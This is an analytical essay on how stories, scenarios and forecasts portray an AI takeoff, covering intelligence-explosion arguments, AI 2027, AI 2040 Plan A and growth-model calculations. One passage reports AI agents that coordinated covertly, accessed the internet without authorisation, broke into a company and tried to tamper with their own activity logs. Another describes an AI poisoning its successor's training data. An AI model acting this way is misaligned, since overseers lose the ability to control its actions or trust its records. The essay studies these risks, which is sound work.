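# How stories and scenarios can portray an AI takeoff

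## What an AI takeoff is and why people might not see it

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from roughly human-level ability at AI research to far beyond it, largely because the systems do the research themselves. Most of a takeoff would happen inside the computers of a few companies, possibly faster than people can read and by methods that people do not understand. Anyone who describes one, as novelists, forecasters and safety researchers have, must therefore decide how much of it a witness could have known.

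### Good's argument and its modern form

The idea goes back to 1965 and the statistician Irving John Good, who published it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the machine the last invention that people would need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He opened by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so the article was not mainly a warning.

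If each machine can design a better one, improvement continues, but it doesn't necessarily speed up, which leaves a gap in Good's argument. Each step could be harder than the one before and take longer. The steps get shorter only if research ability grows faster than research gets difficult. Good had no data to settle this question, which economists now study with growth models.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current version of the argument. The paper has more than twenty authors, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, all writing in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*. They describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Good's argument started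 from a machine cleverer than anyone alive, but theirs requires only systems about as good as expert researchers, because a developer could run so many of them. They estimate that if such systems cost about as much to run as today's, one leading company's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas these companies now employ thousands.

They also list what could hold the process back. Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, experiments need computing power and data, and some tasks may be hard to automate. A training run, in which a company builds a model from data, can take three months or more, and even very clever people or machines have to wait for it to finish.

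Chan and colleagues focus on software improvements, since a company can use a better model at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. A software loop could also be harder for outsiders to see, because it could run in buildings that already exist, while a hardware loop would involve factories, shipments and building permits.

### What the words mean

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better. No machine has to rewrite itself. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, notes that "self" means only that the process feeds back into itself. The report describes several routes. AI systems can write better code and designs for their successors, produce data (such as proofs or worked solutions) for a successor to learn from,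 or divide work among specialists and use the resources this saves to run a larger group.

Journalists often use "recursive self-improvement" more narrowly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses it only for a system that designs and develops its own successor without any human intervention. Recursive self-improvement in this narrow sense has not started, but in the wide sense it arguably has, as Genewein and colleagues say of its weaker forms, with people still doing part of the work. A story that announces "recursive self-improvement" in some year could mean either, so a reader should find out which before comparing it with other accounts.

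Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person, does not qualify because it is superhuman only at Go. Genewein and colleagues use a much stricter definition, under which a superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem, and would finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. Much of a takeoff could happen after AI meets the first definition and before it meets the second.

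The starting line, by contrast, concerns only one occupation, AI research. Chan and colleagues think companies may well automate it before most other work, because it is mostly digital, many of its results are easy to measure, and the companies have unmatched data on how they do it. A takeoff could then be under way while AI systems still failed at some tasks the public gave them, so anyone who judged its pace by a chatbot's mistakes would get it wrong.

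### Fast and slow

In a fast takeoff, AI systems make years' worth of progress in months or less. "Intelligence explosion" is in effect another name for this. In a slow takeoff, the same progress takes many years, perhaps decades, and institutions have time to respond to one change before the next arrives. Genewein and colleagues point out that "singularity" strictly means growth that becomes infinite in a finite time, but that people commonly use it for any rapid takeoff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used it in the loose sense in July 2026, when he said that the singularity had arrived while describing an exponential curve, which never becomes infinite.

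Two examples illustrate a fast takeoff. Chan and colleagues calculate that, under favourable assumptions, AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, asks readers to imagine a century of technological progress, up to 2125, happening within ten years. Both examples involve a tenfold speed-up, but Chan and colleagues are describing AI research, while Forethought is describing technology as a whole. Faster AI research would not necessarily make all technology advance as quickly, because new drugs and materials have to pass through laboratories and factories that AI may not be able to speed up.

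Genewein and colleagues think self-improvement could also fizzle out fairly quickly, because nobody can evaluate the results as fast as machines produce them, or because each further round needs too many resources.

NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (November 2026) reported an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, much of it thanks to AI. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research. Laboratories and evaluators disagree about how far this will go and even how far it has gone. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they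 had already crossed an early warning threshold.

### Four sources of opacity

Opacity is the condition in which people cannot follow a takeoff. It has four sources, and writers tend to run them together.

The simplest reason people might not see a takeoff is secrecy. Companies use new AI systems in their own research before they offer them to anyone else, and Chan and colleagues warn that a substantial part of the automation of that research could happen without outsiders being able to see it. Anthropic was an example in 2026. The Indian Express reported that the models behind its recent speedup were internal, that three of them had finished training between July and October, and that the company had released none of them. This kind of secrecy hides a takeoff from the public, rival firms and most of government, but not from the company's own staff.

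The staff couldn't keep up with a fast takeoff either. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI run that translated Bun, a codebase of 500,000 lines, from one programming language into another in under two weeks. A reviewer who read one line a second for eight hours a day, without stopping to think, would need more than seventeen days to read that much code. A programmer could understand any page of it, but there is too much to review in time, and during a fast takeoff the next version would be ready before the reviewer had finished this one.

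Incomprehension is a different problem, because more time would not solve it. Mathematics offers a mild example. Genewein and colleagues note that AI systems have produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A mathematician can then know that a theorem holds before anyone understands why. In a takeoff, the equivalent would be a training method that clearly works, for reasons nobody at the company can follow. Incomprehension may also grow because people lose skills. Chan and colleagues expect that staff who do less and less of the research could lose the expertise they would need to find faults in it.

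The last source is concealment by the AI itself. In July 2026 OpenAI set roughly 1,200 internal agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the others. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity. Although this was not a takeoff, it shows that current systems will sometimes try to tamper with the records on which overseers depend. Further investigation can't remove the bias in this kind of evidence, because people only learn of concealment that fails. Good's proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell its makers how to control it looks weaker in this light.

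Any of the four can occur without the others. A government laboratory could improve its research systems steadily over fifteen years and publish nothing. That takeoff would be slow, and the staff would understand each step, but the public would see none of it. A developer could keep nothing secret, publishing every model and every log, while the models improve by methods that none of the experts who download them can understand. A system could also conceal something small and simple, such as one deleted line in a log, during a slow and otherwise open project.

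These obstacles to seeing a takeoff also need different remedies. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that reviewers form a clearer picture the more access they have. That is surely right when the obstacle is secrecy, but access helps much less with speed or incomprehension. If an AI has altered the records, access could make matters worse, because the reviewers would trust what they had seen. Evidence can be hard to interpret even without these obstacles. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the confidential material its researchers saw had several plausible interpretations.

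### Three kinds of account, four viewpoints

An account is any description of a takeoff, and most accounts are one of three kinds. Fiction consists of novels and short stories, which need a believable world but don't have to predict when a takeoff will happen.

A scenario is a dated, step-by-step description of one possible future, written to inform. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. Because it gives dates, readers can compare it with later events, which they could not do with a novel. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* put the speedup at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario's timeline.

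A safety analysis is an argument about how AI could cause harm, often illustrated with an invented company and model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines several pathways to catastrophe instead of narrating one. It argues that every step in a pathway needs its own evidence, because support for one step does not carry over to the whole chain. It also criticizes popular accounts for beginning with a machine that becomes conscious and turns on its makers, since the mechanisms of harm require neither consciousness nor hostility.

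Whatever its kind, an account has a viewpoint, meaning the person or thing whose knowledge limits what the account tells. One event seen from four viewpoints will show the difference. Suppose that in March an AI system inside a developer secretly alters the training data of its successor, so that the successor will share its aims. (Chan and colleagues name this danger; they speak of AI systems that "poison" the development of the next generation.)

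An outsider learns in June that the company has released a surprisingly good model. Someone inside the company sees a training run finish on schedule and perhaps notices one odd number on a chart. The AI was there for all of it, but a human author has to invent its experience, which may have been very strange. Genewein and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by their co-author Marcus Hutter, suggest that minds living inside a computer might notice no intelligence explosion, only an outside world that slows down enormously. An omniscient narrator tells the reader in March that the AI has tampered with the data.

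It is hard to write an account of a takeoff that is both honest about its opacity and useful. A writer who shows only what people at the time could see has little to show. Vernor Vinge, who held that people cannot read the future beyond a singularity, kept almost everything hidden in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), where a few survivors live on after an extinction that may have been a singularity, without knowing what happened. Describing the tampering directly gives forecasters a mechanism to think about. But no observer in that world could have known of the tampering, so forecasters cannot watch for it or check afterwards whether it took place. Only the odd number on the chart would serve both the story and the forecast, and it is far from clear that a real company would notice such a number or let anyone outside see it.

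## Deciding what the account is for and what a forecaster needs from it

An author should decide what an account is for before choosing its viewpoint, because the purpose determines which of its sentences readers should judge by later events. If a novelist writes that AI escapes human control in 2031 and that doesn't happen, the novel is no worse, but a forecaster who predicted the same thing was wrong.

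### Predicting, exploring and recommending

*Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) uses Börjeson and colleagues' general classification of scenarios. Predictive scenarios describe what will happen, explorative scenarios describe what could happen, and normative scenarios describe how to reach a particular goal.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say their goal is to predict accurately, not to recommend anything. They tried to be concrete enough for people to judge years later who had been right. The second of their two endings fits this aim less well than the first. After finishing an ending in which the race to build better AI continues, they added one in which people slow down, because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome.

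Britain's Government Office for Science published an explorative example, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026. Its staff picked six factors that are both influential and very uncertain, combined them in different ways, and wrote up five of the combinations as narratives. Kieslich and colleagues instead asked news readers, content creators and technology developers in the European Union to each write a story of about 300 words on how generative AI might harm the news five years into the future. The best tenth of the stories earned their writers a £2 bonus for being creative, specific, believable and plausible, but no bonus depended on whether a story came true.

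Takeoff stories often also aim to warn or entertain. An author who wants to warn picks a future that is bad and plausible enough to deserve attention, even if a milder one is more likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put their warning in the title of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A warning can succeed by leading readers to prevent the future it describes, so a forecaster cannot score it just by checking what happened. A story meant to entertain needs characters, conflict and an ending, whether or not a real takeoff would have them.

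Many works mix these aims. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* in a livelier style, and his co-authors credited him with the fun parts. Readers of such a work have to ask whether the writers included a vivid detail because they thought it likely or because it would keep people reading.

### AI 2040, a recommended course

The most detailed normative account is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, released in July 2026. The organisation called it "a recommendation, not a prediction". Its staff think the events in it should happen and consider them plausible enough to aim for. In the story, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, told Axios that the aim was to spread the development over "maybe a decade or so" rather than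 a single year (*First look*, 2026).

Alexander, who worked on some of the text, explains the premise in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). America has extra foresight and determination and makes only good choices. Everyone else behaves naturally, which includes thwarting America whenever that benefits them. Larsen and his co-authors therefore had to find a deal that China would accept out of self-interest and that would hold even if both sides tried to cheat.

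*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) goes through the story's chapters, which run year by year from 2027. Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little, and AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. In 2029 the president proposes a joint slowdown and China agrees, partly because it fears what might happen if America reached superintelligence first and acted on it. All new training runs stop, while existing models keep running. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, each country sends inspectors to the other's sites, and by the end of the year each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of its computing power.

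Research restarts in 2030 under four principles, which Kokotajlo explained in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Governments slow research whenever safety requires more time. Companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models, although customers' conversations stay private. Other companies and countries catch up with the leaders, so that no small group controls the best AI. Lastly, the progress has to be reversible. If the deal collapsed after several years, both sides would have far more computing power than when they signed it, and the race would resume at a higher speed. Hamamoto describes the remedy, in which China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, within reach of the rival's army, so that whichever country broke the deal would lose them.

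By 2032 the American economy is growing by about 50 percent a year. Fees on computing power and robots pay for a dividend that reaches about $1 million per American adult in 2035. That year AI matches the top human experts in every field, and governments hold it there while researchers work on alignment, the problem of making an AI's aims match what people want. In 2040 regulators loosen the limits, and AI starts advancing toward superintelligence again. By then people have handed over so much to AI systems that they could no longer shut them all down.

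Larsen and his co-authors limit the delay because they do not expect the deal to last. *Introducing Plan A* compares it with arms control treaties, some of which survived for decades and some for barely two years. The team also calculates that a secret project running on the few uncounted chips would need somewhat more than a decade to become dangerous. Chips and training methods keep improving, so eventually a university's computers might be enough to train a dangerous AI, at which point inspecting the big data centres would no longer help.

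"Not a prediction" applies to only part of the text. According to Hamamoto, the team recommends carrying out Plan A and predicts the effects that would follow. "The economy grows by 50 percent in 2032" is therefore a conditional forecast, which applies only if governments make the deal. It isn't always clear which sentences are forecasts. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Richard Ngo, who criticised drafts of the scenario, complained that readers cannot tell what they should aim for from what is there for realism. Larsen replied by pointing to a supplement that sorts the two. The dividend shows why readers need the supplement. In 2032 each American adult receives $45,000 and people outside America receive an average of only $1,200, and only a note explains that the team regards this difference as a concession to politics and not as fair.

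The work also sketches other courses America might take in 2029. Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, estimated how each would turn out if America attempted it from early that year, and five of the six gave odds that it would happen. Hamamoto reproduces the figures.

| Plan | Course | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
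| A | Verified slowdown with China and open research | about 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotage China's projects and spend the lead on safety | about 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Buy time through domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Race at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |
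| S | Halt progress for at least a few years | no estimate | no estimate | no separate estimate |

Lifland has very little confidence in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than plans B to D. The odds in the last column show that the scenario's purpose is normative, since the team devoted most of the document to a course that none of the five gives more than a 15 percent chance. Published figures for the scenario also differ, possibly because the team was still revising the document in September. Rodriguez and Cox give 5–20 percent for Plan A "or something like it", and they put the share of Americans in work at 8 percent by 2036–37, whereas Hamamoto puts it at 17 percent in 2038. Anyone who quotes a number from the scenario should therefore say which version it came from.

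### Six things a forecaster needs

A forecaster reads an account to put probabilities on events, and later to check how good those probabilities were. Six things in an account help with this: a causal mechanism with numbers, dated claims, a stated probability, signs that would distinguish its future from others, branches that depend on decisions, and alternatives to the main story.

A mechanism explains how one event causes the next, and numbers let a reader check whether the cause is large enough to produce the effect. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that training their fictional Agent-1 took 4 × 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, 200 times as many as training GPT-4. A reader who doubts that a company could have assembled enough chips in time can work out which later events would be delayed, and by how much. Good described machines designing better machines but gave no rate, so his readers can't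 make a similar calculation.

A forecaster needs dates, because without them a claim about the future can never be proved wrong. In August 2021 Kokotajlo published a year-by-year scenario that predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping export controls on AI chips, and readers could check it against events each year. He and his colleagues consider it surprisingly successful, though they admit it got many things wrong. Gwern Branwen's short story "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" sets its takeoff in "20XX", so readers can't check its timing. Ngo wanted to remove all the dates from Plan A because he thought readers would fixate on 2040 and ignore the details. Mowshowitz answered that critics would then have complained about the missing dates, which would be a fair complaint from a forecaster.

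A story follows one path, which may not be the one its author thinks most likely, so the author needs to state how probable that path is or where it lies in the range of possibilities. Kokotajlo and colleagues did this for *AI 2027* in a November 2025 note. Their mode, the single most likely year for human-level AI, had been 2027, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. According to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his co-authors' ranged from 2031 to 2035. A reader who took the title as the team's central estimate would have been off by as much as eight years. Novelists almost never state such odds, and Vinge doesn't in *Marooned in Realtime*.

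A sign that a scenario is coming true is useful only if it would be less likely in other futures. Chinese inspectors in American data centres would be strong evidence for something like Plan A, since nobody would expect them in a race. By contrast, *AI 2027* opens in mid-2025 with AI agents that are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. Such agents fit a slow takeoff, or none, about as well as a fast one, so readers who saw them appear learned little about what would follow.

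If an account branches on decisions, a forecaster can separate what people will choose from what happens after they choose. The 2029 fork in Plan A does this clearly. GO-Science deliberately left British government action out of its scenarios so that officials could add their own policies and see what changes. The scenarios serve those officials well, but an outside forecaster would have to write the branches first.

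Lastly, a forecaster needs more than one story to spread probability across. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, offers five futures ranging from a new AI winter (a period in which progress and investment dry up) to an intelligence explosion. *AI 2027* tells one story until it splits into separate endings, although Kokotajlo and colleagues planned to pay thousands of dollars in prizes for rival scenarios. The futures also have to exclude one another, because probabilities for overlapping futures do not have to add up to 100 percent. GO-Science's five narratives overlap, since it says that the real future will contain elements of all of them.

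### Planning without a best guess

Some analysts doubt that planners should want best guesses. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of treating them as point estimates to optimise around. (Large language models wrote most of the first draft, which the researchers directed, checked and revised.) They compare AI with a war over Taiwan. Defence planners disagree about how likely that war is but prepare for it because it is plausible and would matter a great deal. Sarma and colleagues want governments to choose AI scenarios the same way and to favour those nobody has prepared for.

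They have good reason to distrust the numbers. In one large survey, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. The same researchers put the full automation of labour at 2116. Some of that 69-year gap is real, since companies would need time to put the machines to work, but rewording the question can by itself move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

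A second complaint is that a bare probability doesn't help anyone decide. If an official learns that some event has a 20 percent chance, she still does not know whether her policy would make it 10 percent or 30. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to answer conditional questions about how the outlook would change under different investments or treaties. They also propose triggers, observable events that would make planners revise their assumptions, such as an AI system completing by itself software projects that last several weeks, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

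Planners would mainly lose the ability to find out that they were wrong. A scenario that only had to be plausible is still plausible after something else happens. Sarma and colleagues themselves regret that the field has no resolved forecasts to check anyone's judgement against, and it can only get them if people commit to probabilities in advance. Their approach also still depends on probabilities, because a government can imagine far more plausible disasters than it can afford to prepare for, and when it chooses among them it is estimating likelihoods without writing them down. Company secrecy is a further problem for the second trigger. Sarma and colleagues concede that outsiders inferring the level of automation from indirect signals would do much worse than the companies' own monitoring, so the government might learn that the threshold had been passed only if a company told it.

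### Testing a policy by writing the story

Larsen, Kokotajlo and their colleagues wrote a story to recommend a policy because they think stories expose bad policies. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that anyone proposing a policy try to write a plausible, detailed scenario in which it makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next. Scenario scrutiny tests one plan, while scenario planning explores many possible futures to prepare for them.

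One of the post's examples is retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI. This worked in earlier waves of automation because there were other jobs to move to. In a story where AI does all office work, the retrained workers move to manual jobs, and the writer has to decide how long it takes AI researchers to solve robotics and automate those too. Legal liability for AI companies would also do little in the world of *AI 2027*. There, the leading company uses an AI called Agent-4 to make its research fifty times as fast, without knowing whether it can trust the system, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company must either keep using Agent-4 or lose its lead, and the threat of a lawsuit would hardly affect that choice.

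The team also used the method to find a mistake in its own plan. In an early draft, America and China agreed to a pause before anyone had built the technology to verify it. The writers added a crash programme to develop that technology, and they say this changed their real priorities as well as the story.

A scenario in which a policy succeeds doesn't prove that the policy is good. The AI Futures Project compares such a scenario to a blueprint, which a builder should submit but which isn't enough to win the contract. The group also acknowledges other drawbacks. Readers can't tell which parts of a story the author is sure of, since nobody writes "then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". Policymakers can read a list of principles much faster than a story. Writing out a future in detail can also make it seem more likely to its author.

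Friedman raises the most serious objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He argues that a story meant to stress-test a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy depends on. The AI Futures Project tells writers to ask whether every actor is following its incentives, but Plan A exempts the American government from that question, so he has a point by the team's own standard. The defence is that the story tests whether the plan would work if America adopted it, and the team did publish low odds that it will. That is a fair reply, but it leaves Plan A tested successfully against Chinese incentives and untested against American ones, which are at least as likely to make it fail.

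For forecasters, the most useful part of the exercise may be the table of plans, because it contains conditional estimates of the kind that Sarma and colleagues ask for. Lifland estimates that moving from a race to a verified slowdown would raise the chance of avoiding a takeover from 25 to 72 percent. Friedman cites another estimate, a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. But America can follow only one course from 2029, so nobody will be able to check most of these estimates.

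## Setting the speed of the takeoff

Every account of a takeoff implies a growth model, even if its author never wrote one down. Suppose that in a novel, a company's best AI matches its human researchers in January and far surpasses them by December. The novelist has assumed how much research separates those two levels and how fast the company can do it. A forecaster who doubts the December date needs to know which assumption to dispute.

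A reader can make the model explicit by writing down what is improving, what work improves it, how much harder that work becomes, and what stays fixed in the meantime (usually the supply of chips). Most stories give only a few dates and levels of ability, but the reader can often work out the rest from these.

### The progress multiplier

The usual measure of pace is the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues give their fictional company, OpenBrain, a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, meaning it makes as much progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier covers everything that takes time, including waiting for experiments to finish, so a company whose programmers work ten times as fast does not have a multiplier of 10.

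The multiplier covers only algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into capable AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of ordinary progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, which in their story keeps growing at its normal rate. They therefore estimate that a multiplier of 10 makes total progress about 5 times as fast as normal. The last column below applies this reasoning to every stage by averaging the multiplier with 1. The multipliers for November and December come from the scenario's technical supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025).

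| Date in the story | Months of ordinary algorithmic progress per calendar month (the multiplier) | Time to make a year's algorithmic progress | Months of ordinary total progress per calendar month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 8 months | 1.25 |
| January 2027 | 3 | 4 months | 2 |
| March 2027 | 4 | 3 months | 2.5 |
| June 2027 | 10 | 5 weeks | 5.5 |
| August 2027 | 25 | 2 weeks | 13 |
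| September 2027 | 50 | 1 week | 25.5 |
| November 2027 | 250 | 1.5 days | about 125 |
| December 2027 | 2,000 | 4 hours | about 1,000 |

If each multiplier holds until the next one, OpenBrain makes more than nine years of ordinary algorithmic progress in the first nine months of 2027, and two-thirds of it comes in August and September.

Readers need to know which column of the table a claim refers to. METR (2025) asked forecasters about a threefold acceleration in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, so its question refers to the last column. OpenBrain passes that threshold some time between March and June, not in January 2027, as METR's explanation of the threshold as "a year's progress every four months" might suggest.

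A multiplier is also a relative speed, so it does not show how far the research can go. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a training cost that has been halving every year. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before the researchers ran out of improvements. They would find in a few weeks all the improvements that human researchers would have found in five to ten years.

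The multiplier is far smaller than the size of the AI workforce would suggest. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of an AI called Agent-3, which match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times human speed, but research goes only 4 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that coding might become 100 times as fast, but researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. The company gains mainly by using its chips better. It can put all of them behind its most important project, run smaller experiments, and catch bugs before they waste a run. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied rough guesses for each of these gains, got 5.8, and settled on 5.

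The same method gave 417 for an AI that matches the best human researcher at everything, which they rejected as too high. They turned to surveys instead. If everyone at the company worked thirty times as fast, with a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thought, research would go about 7 times as fast. Having thirty times as many workers multiplies that by 3, and making all of them as good as the best multiplies it by another 2.5. Copies share blind spots, which roughly halves the total, to 26. A second survey-based estimate came to 24, so they chose 25.

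The surveys were tiny: three of them had six, eight and five respondents. Both estimates also include the same factor of 2.5, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that if the first method is badly wrong for full researchers, it may be wrong for coders too.

### The feedback loop in numbers

A multiplier gives the pace at one moment. How the pace changes depends on whether research ability grows faster than research gets harder, a question Good left open. A short calculation shows the difference this makes.

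Let R be all the research done so far and S the level of the software, and suppose that

S = R^r

The exponent r is the number of times S doubles when R doubles once. Suppose also that AI systems now do all the research, so research per month is proportional to S.

To double S, the AI systems must multiply R by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the systems are now working twice as fast, so each doubling takes

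2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table starts from a first doubling of four months.

| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | First four doublings, in months | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4 | 13 months |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 40 months |
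| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 4, 5.4, 7.2, 9.8 | 18 years |

At r = 2, each doubling of S takes less time than the last. The twenty-first would take less than three hours, and an infinite series of doublings would take only about 14 months in total. S can't actually become infinite, so the calculation must stop applying before then. At r = 1, growth is exponential and the doubling time stays constant. At r = 0.7, the systems keep improving, but ever more slowly, and the takeoff fizzles.

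Nobody has measured r for AI systems that do all the research, because none exist. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that Tom Davidson, who has built several takeoff models, put it at 2 as of 2022. Their own estimate depends heavily on a guess about how long human researchers would take to improve an AI that matches a company's median researcher until it matches the best one. They assume that the field has done about ten years' worth of research by the time the first AI exists. If human researchers would need five more years to produce the second, R grows by half, or 0.6 doublings. They estimate that this step makes research about five times as fast, or 2.3 doublings, so r is about 4. If human researchers would need ten years instead of five, r is about 2.3.

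Such disagreements hardly affect the date when r is well above 1. If the first doubling takes four months, the explosion comes after about 10 months at r = 4 and 12 months at r = 2.3. The disagreements matter a great deal when r is near 1, because the explosion takes about three years at r = 1.2 and never happens at r = 1.

A reader can also work backwards from the doubling times in a story to r. Suppose that the AI in a novel doubles its ability in six months, then in three months, then in six weeks, so that each doubling takes half as long as the last. No finite r gives that result, because the factor 2^(1/r − 1) is always more than a half. The novelist has assumed either that research never gets harder or that the company keeps adding chips or some other input that the story doesn't mention.

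The most important thing the calculation leaves out is the limit on computing power. AI researchers who think twice as fast do not get twice as much research done if they have to wait for the same chips to run their experiments. Suppose doubling S makes research only 1.41 times as fast. At r = 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the last, so it takes the same amount of time, and the explosion becomes steady growth. Under Amdahl's law, a related rule in computer science, if a tenth of a job cannot go any faster, the whole job can never go more than ten times as fast.

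Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments. They think skill in choosing experiments could eventually make research at least 1,000 times as productive as it is with the best humans choosing. They base this on seeing no sharp drop in the value of extra skill among the best human researchers, and no reason to think humans are near the limits of intelligence. This is weak support for the 1,000-fold estimate, which the later part of the takeoff depends on.

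### How the published models differ

Davidson built an influential early model in 2023, when forecasters often estimated the computing power needed for human-level AI by comparing it with the brain. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) summarizes his model. Davidson divided research on software and chips into many tasks, and forecast how much effective compute would have to increase for AI to go from automating 20 percent of them to automating them all. He then used a growth model to calculate how much the extra research from automation would improve software efficiency. With his settings, human-level AI arrived in 2040. Chips and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

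In 2025 Davidson and his colleague Houlden at Forethought studied a narrower case, in which software improves without any additional computing power. To judge whether an explosion would follow, they relied mainly on how quickly AI developers had learned to reach the same performance with less computing power. There are data on this trend, but they come from a period when humans did nearly all the research.

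For the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland instead started by estimating how long humans alone, with a fixed supply of chips, would need to get from one level of AI to the next. Their medians were about 4 years from a superhuman coder to an AI that matches the best researcher, 19 years from there to an AI vastly better than any researcher, and 95 years from there to superintelligence. They then applied the multipliers to these times. A constant multiplier of 25 would shorten the 19 years to nine months, and a constant 250 would shorten them to less than one month. Because the multiplier rises during the interval, their simulation gives a median of 0.3 years, or about four months.

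The whole takeoff lasts about a year at the median, but the ranges are very wide. For the 95-year gap, the 80 percent interval runs from 2.4 years to a million years. If a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. The median date is April 2028, four months later than in the story.

The *AI Futures Model* replaced this forecast in December 2025. It divides the process into three stages. AI first automates coding, then automates research taste (skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them), and finally improves itself without human researchers. More automated coding soon stops helping because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. Better taste can keep the loop going because it gets more out of each experiment. Each doubling takes less time than the last if taste improves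 faster than good ideas become hard to find, which is another way of stating the condition that r exceeds 1.

The model's runs range from a takeoff of a few months to one that stalls until the company gets more chips. With Lifland's settings, the chance that superintelligence would follow the full automation of coding was 26 percent within a year and 43 percent within three years. He raised these to 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out automated chip design and manufacturing and a possible shift to research that needs fewer experiments. *AI 2027* covers roughly the same interval in nine months, so Lifland, who co-wrote it, now gives a takeoff that fast less than a one-in-three chance. Kokotajlo thinks the model is the best of its kind, but trusts it less on how fast a takeoff would go than on when it would start.

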